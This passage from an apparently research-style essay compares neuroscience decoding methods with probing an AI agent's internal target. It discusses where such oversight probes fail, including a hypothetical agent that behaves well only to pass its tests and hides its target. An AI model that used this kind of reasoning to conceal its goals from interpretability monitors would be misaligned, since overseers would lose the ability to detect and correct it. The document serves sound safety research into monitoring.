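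Freeborn works mainly with small, well-defined problems and leaves language models for later, so it is unclear how fragmented language models' representations of targets would be. Tests on held-out conditions reduce the risk, and Zeng and Wang's results for hidden contexts suggest that some codes in language models do generalise. But an overseer would most want the decoder to work in situations with no records, such as the first time a system could disable its own off-switch, and a test on held-out shopping tasks provides little evidence that it would.

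A more flexible decoder could read a wider range of codes, and some researchers argue that a probe should be about as complex as the network it examines. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme example of systems that caption images by training a language model on the output of a frozen image network. The language model is technically a very powerful probe, but it would be odd to conclude that the image network had written the captions.

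### Can researchers vary and label the target on its own?

In a brain experiment, the experimenter chooses the task and knows what counts as success, but the variable of interest often changes together with something else, as when the monkeys always did the memory task last. Conditions are easier to balance for an AI agent, and the effect of not balancing them is easy to calculate. If a shopping agent had "lowest price" as its target on 90 per cent of its grocery runs and "fastest delivery" on 90 per cent of its furniture runs, a probe that detected only groceries and furniture would predict the target correctly 90 per cent of the time.

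Wang and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by trying to predict the agent's needs without any activations. Predictions from the length of the text and the number of turns scored 0.751 for condensing, so the probe's 0.831 was only a modest improvement. For retrieving, they scored 0.552, far below the probe's 0.765. The retrieving result is therefore better evidence that the activations contain information beyond text length and the number of turns.

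The labels came from another language model, which read the records and marked the points where an agent needed to condense or retrieve. This is practical for 72,912 decision points, but labeling targets this way would be risky because an annotator can judge an agent's target only from what the agent says and does. If the agent is hiding its target, the annotator may label it wrongly, and the probe will learn the mistake.

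Researchers have no labels for an unintended target, but they could plant known targets in many models and train a decoder on those. They would have to assume that different models use similar codes and that a planted target resembles one that arises by accident. *High-level interpretability* suggests another approach that needs no label for the bad target. If a system has been pursuing a good outcome and the information it uses to choose actions suddenly changes, its developers could shut it down and investigate. This would miss a bad target that had been there from the start, and harmless changes might also trigger a shutdown.

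### The data processing inequality

Even a perfectly labelled target might play no part in the system's choices. *MINT*, which presents tools for measuring neural information, warns that behaviour may depend on little or none of the information that neurons encode. Nora Belrose, the reader who objected to the treatment of probe scores in *High-level interpretability*, raised a more basic problem.

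The objection rests on the data processing inequality. For any function t applied to an input X, and any variable Y,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

If X is the picture of a maze and t(X) is the activity of a layer, t(X) cannot have more mutual information with the cheese's location than X does. Measuring mutual information therefore cannot reveal where the agent works out its target.

The usual reply is that probes measure usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an encrypted message. The message contains full information about an enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing. They define the information that a limited set V of predictors can use as

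I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor in V gives to the correct answer when it has access to X. Higher values mean worse predictions. H_V(Y) is the same measure for the best predictor in V without access to X.

Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b, which are each +1 or −1 at random, and Y is their product. The input determines Y, so the mutual information between the input and Y is 1 bit. The linearly usable information is zero, because a linear predictor can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half. If a unit in the next layer computes ab, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is still 1 bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the computation creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. For linear regression,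 usable information is proportional to R², so many probing studies already report a version of it.

The inequality assumes that the variable affects the activations only through the input, which may not be true of a target. Among a thousand fixed thermostats with different settings, the room temperature T carries no information about a thermostat's setting T*, but the first hidden unit, ReLU(T* − T), depends on it. When a target comes from the weights and varies between systems, the activations can contain information about it that the input lacks.

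Usable information therefore answers Belrose's objection, but it only shows what a decoder can extract. A network's next layer also computes weighted sums, so it could extract the same information, but it might not.

### Who did the work, the network or the probe?

One possible explanation for a probe's success is that the variable was already easy to read from the input, so the network need not have done any interesting computation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore counts a representation as learned only if the same type of probe fails on the raw input. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of many facts about the world, so a network that receives such counts need not have learned those facts.

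The other explanation is that the probe learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and trained new probes to predict these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

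| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small nonlinear network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on the model's second layer had lower accuracy (96.6 per cent) than those on the first, but higher selectivity (31.4).

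Random labels are an imperfect control, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe scored about 74 per cent on random labels, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the activations may also help with the control task. If they identify each word clearly, the probe can easily attach random labels to words, so its high score comes partly from the activations.

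The control should therefore match the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore trained the control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the shopping agent, a researcher could shuffle the target labels among runs with the same context and wording.

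### Information that reaches the choice

Neither usable information nor control tasks look at behaviour. Neuroscientists have a measure that does, called intersection information. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, for behaviour, define it for a stimulus S, a neural response R and a choice C:

I_II = min{ SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C) }

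SI stands for shared information. The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share, and the second is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share. Taking the smaller term makes the result zero if the response carries no information about the stimulus, or none about the choice.

The best-known application is *Complementary Contributions of Spike Timing and Spike Rate to Perceptual Decisions* (Zuo, Safaai and colleagues, 2015). Five rats learned to touch a surface with their whiskers and turn left or right depending on its roughness. They typically touched the surface three times, for about 44 milliseconds each, and chose correctly 76.9 per cent of the time. For each touch, the researchers calculated a rate score, which was the spike count, and a timing score, which weighted each spike by when it occurred. The weights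 averaged zero so that the spike count had little effect on the timing score.

Pica and colleagues applied their measure to 299 neurons from the rats' primary touch cortex. Rate and timing carried similar amounts of information about the texture. But about 80 per cent of the timing information was also information about the rat's choice, compared with about 30 per cent for rate. They conclude that only timing is read out efficiently.

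The 30 per cent is weaker evidence of use than it looks. Suppose there are two equally common textures, and a neuron carries a weak signal about them that has no influence on the rat. The signal and the choice will still agree more often than chance, because both depend on the texture. If the rat is right a fraction p of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the neuron's, the intersection information is roughly

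(2p − 1)²

of the neuron's information about the texture. With p = 0.769, that is 29 per cent. A neuron that the rat ignored could therefore score about as well as the rate code did, though not nearly as well as the timing code.

Comparing individual trials gives better evidence. Zuo and colleagues decoded the texture from each touch and checked whether the rat did better when the decoded texture was right. With the ignored neuron in the example, the rat would do equally well either way. In the primary touch cortex, the rats chose correctly 4.1 percentage points more often when the texture decoded from firing rate was right, 7.6 points more often when the texture decoded from spike timing was right, and 9.1 points more often when the texture decoded from both together was right. When the rate and timing of the same neuron pointed to opposite choices, the rat's choice matched the timing 59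 per cent of the time. Rate therefore probably matters too, but less than timing.

This still doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, point out that activity can correlate with a choice because it causes the choice, because the choice affects the activity through feedback, or because something else affects both. For example, attention might make a rat's neurons more accurate and also improve its choices. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these cases. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, therefore recommend combining the measure with experiments that change the neural activity. In 2015, Zuo and colleagues considered such experiments unfeasible for texture. A rat feels a texture by moving its own whiskers, so artificial signals would have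 to replace the real ones and arrive exactly when the rat expected them.

For an AI agent, S could be the assigned target, R the probe's reading and C the target the agent's purchases actually serve. If the agent always obeyed, p would be 1, and even a signal the agent ignored would score 100 per cent. The measure is useful only if the agent sometimes fails or disobeys, which is also why the rats' task was difficult enough to produce errors.

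### Changing the activations

In an artificial network, researchers can change the activity that seems to represent the target and check whether the agent's choices change, which is the experiment that was missing for the rats. Neuroscientists can also change neural activity with light or electrical stimulation, but less precisely. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes how these tools have moved neuroscience towards questions of cause and increased the demand for more precise tools.

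The edit has to follow the direction in which activity changes with the goal, which is usually not the direction of the decoder's weights. For the two units that mixed a goal and a stimulus, r₁ = 2g + s and r₂ = g + 2s, the activity is (3, 3) when both variables are +1. Changing the goal to −1 should move the activity by −2 × (2, 1), to (−1, 1), which is what the network itself produces for that goal and stimulus. If a researcher instead moves the activity along the decoder's weights, (2, −1), until the decoder reads −1, the activity becomes (0.6, 4.2). The goal readout is correct, but the stimulus readout has risen from 1 to 2.6, a value that never occurs. Any change in the agent's behaviour could then be a response to the distorted stimulus.

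If a targeted edit to certain activations switches the agent from the cheapest product to the fastest delivery, and random edits of the same size do not, that is strong evidence that those activations affect the choice. A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may hold several copies of the same information. This might be why changing one layer of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect.

One alternative on Macke and Nienborg's list, that the activity results from the choice, is easier to exclude in a transformer than in a brain. During a single pass, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so activations computed before the model picks a token cannot result from that pick. But once the model has written down part of a plan, a probe on later tokens may only be detecting the written plan.

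### Whose target is it?

People and other animals can represent the goals of others, but this rarely causes trouble in decoding experiments. A monkey working alone for juice, for example, doesn't need to track anyone else's goal. Language models learn from text by and about many people, and to predict what a character does next, a model has to represent what the character wants. Similarly, the imitation model that represented an expert's subgoals was at first only predicting someone else's behaviour. The maze and GPT-OSS-20B experiments included no second agent, so they could not test whether a probe can distinguish a model's own goal from another agent's.

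Suppose the shopping agent has to deal with a rival buyer who also wants either the lowest price or the fastest delivery. One probe detects whether anyone in the text wants the lowest price, and another detects whether the agent itself does:

| Agent's target | Rival's goal | "Someone wants the lowest price" | "The agent wants the lowest price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | Lowest price | Yes | Yes |
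| Lowest price | Fastest delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Fastest delivery | Lowest price | Yes | No |
| Fastest delivery | Fastest delivery | No | No |

The two probes disagree only in the third row. If the training runs include no rival, a researcher can't use them to tell the probes apart. With all four combinations, a researcher can also test the difference by editing the activations. Changing the agent's own target should change what it buys but not what it predicts about the rival.

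This works if the agent's behaviour reveals its target in at least some runs. It may fail for an agent that behaves well only to pass its tests. Such an agent would represent in detail what its overseers want and act on it throughout testing, so a probe trained on those runs could detect the overseers' wishes instead of the agent's target. He and colleagues list, among the open questions about deception, how a model represents the truth and how it represents an intention to deceive. To separate the agent's target from its overseers' wishes, researchers would need a situation in which pursuing one means giving up the other, and the agent would have to believe the situation was real.

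### What is easier in a network, and what is harder

Some of these problems are easier to study in a network than in a brain. Recordings of a network are complete and free of measurement noise, and repeating a run with the same input and settings gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Suppose a neuron in a brain fires an average of 10 spikes in one condition and 12 in another, with Poisson variation. If each condition is averaged over n trials, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(22/n), so it takes 22 trials of each condition for the difference to be twice its standard error. In a network, one run of each condition is enough to measure the difference in a unit's activation.

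Several methods that neuroscientists rely on exist only because of noise or limited recordings:

| Method | Why brain research needs it | Use on AI activations |
|---|---|---|
| Spike sorting, which assigns each spike to a neuron | One electrode picks up several cells | None |
| Smoothing spikes into a firing rate | Spikes are brief and irregular | None |
| Averaging repeats of the same trial | Responses vary between repeats | None |
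| Combining neurons from separate sessions | Electrodes reach few neurons at once | None |
| Correcting information estimates for few trials | Animals complete a limited number of trials | Sometimes, because a layer has thousands of units |
| Demixing and tests on held-out conditions | Neurons mix variables | Still necessary |
| Decoding each moment separately | Codes change over time | Still useful, across tokens and layers |
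| Intersection information | Precise changes to activity are difficult | A quick check before editing |

*Spike timing in rat somatosensory cortex contributes to behavior* (Mazzoni, Zuo and colleagues, 2013) reduced each spike train to a single score because there were too few trials to analyse the full patterns. Researchers can run more trials with a language model, but they still need to average over different texts, because two texts with the same target differ in topic, length and wording. These differences aren't random, so averaging removes them only if the researchers have balanced the texts.

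Researchers can also read a network's weights, which no one can do for a human brain. But complete access does not guarantee understanding. He and colleagues note that a full map of the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

Brains also have some advantages for decoding. Neuroscientists know from anatomy roughly where to look for touch or planned movement, while someone examining a language model may have to search every layer. Neuroscientists can also choose tasks in which an animal's goal is fairly clear, and they don't have to work out which of many characters the animal is playing, as someone studying a language model might. An animal's neural code can change as it learns, but developers can retrain a whole model at once, and each time they would need to test the decoder again and perhaps refit it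 with new labels.
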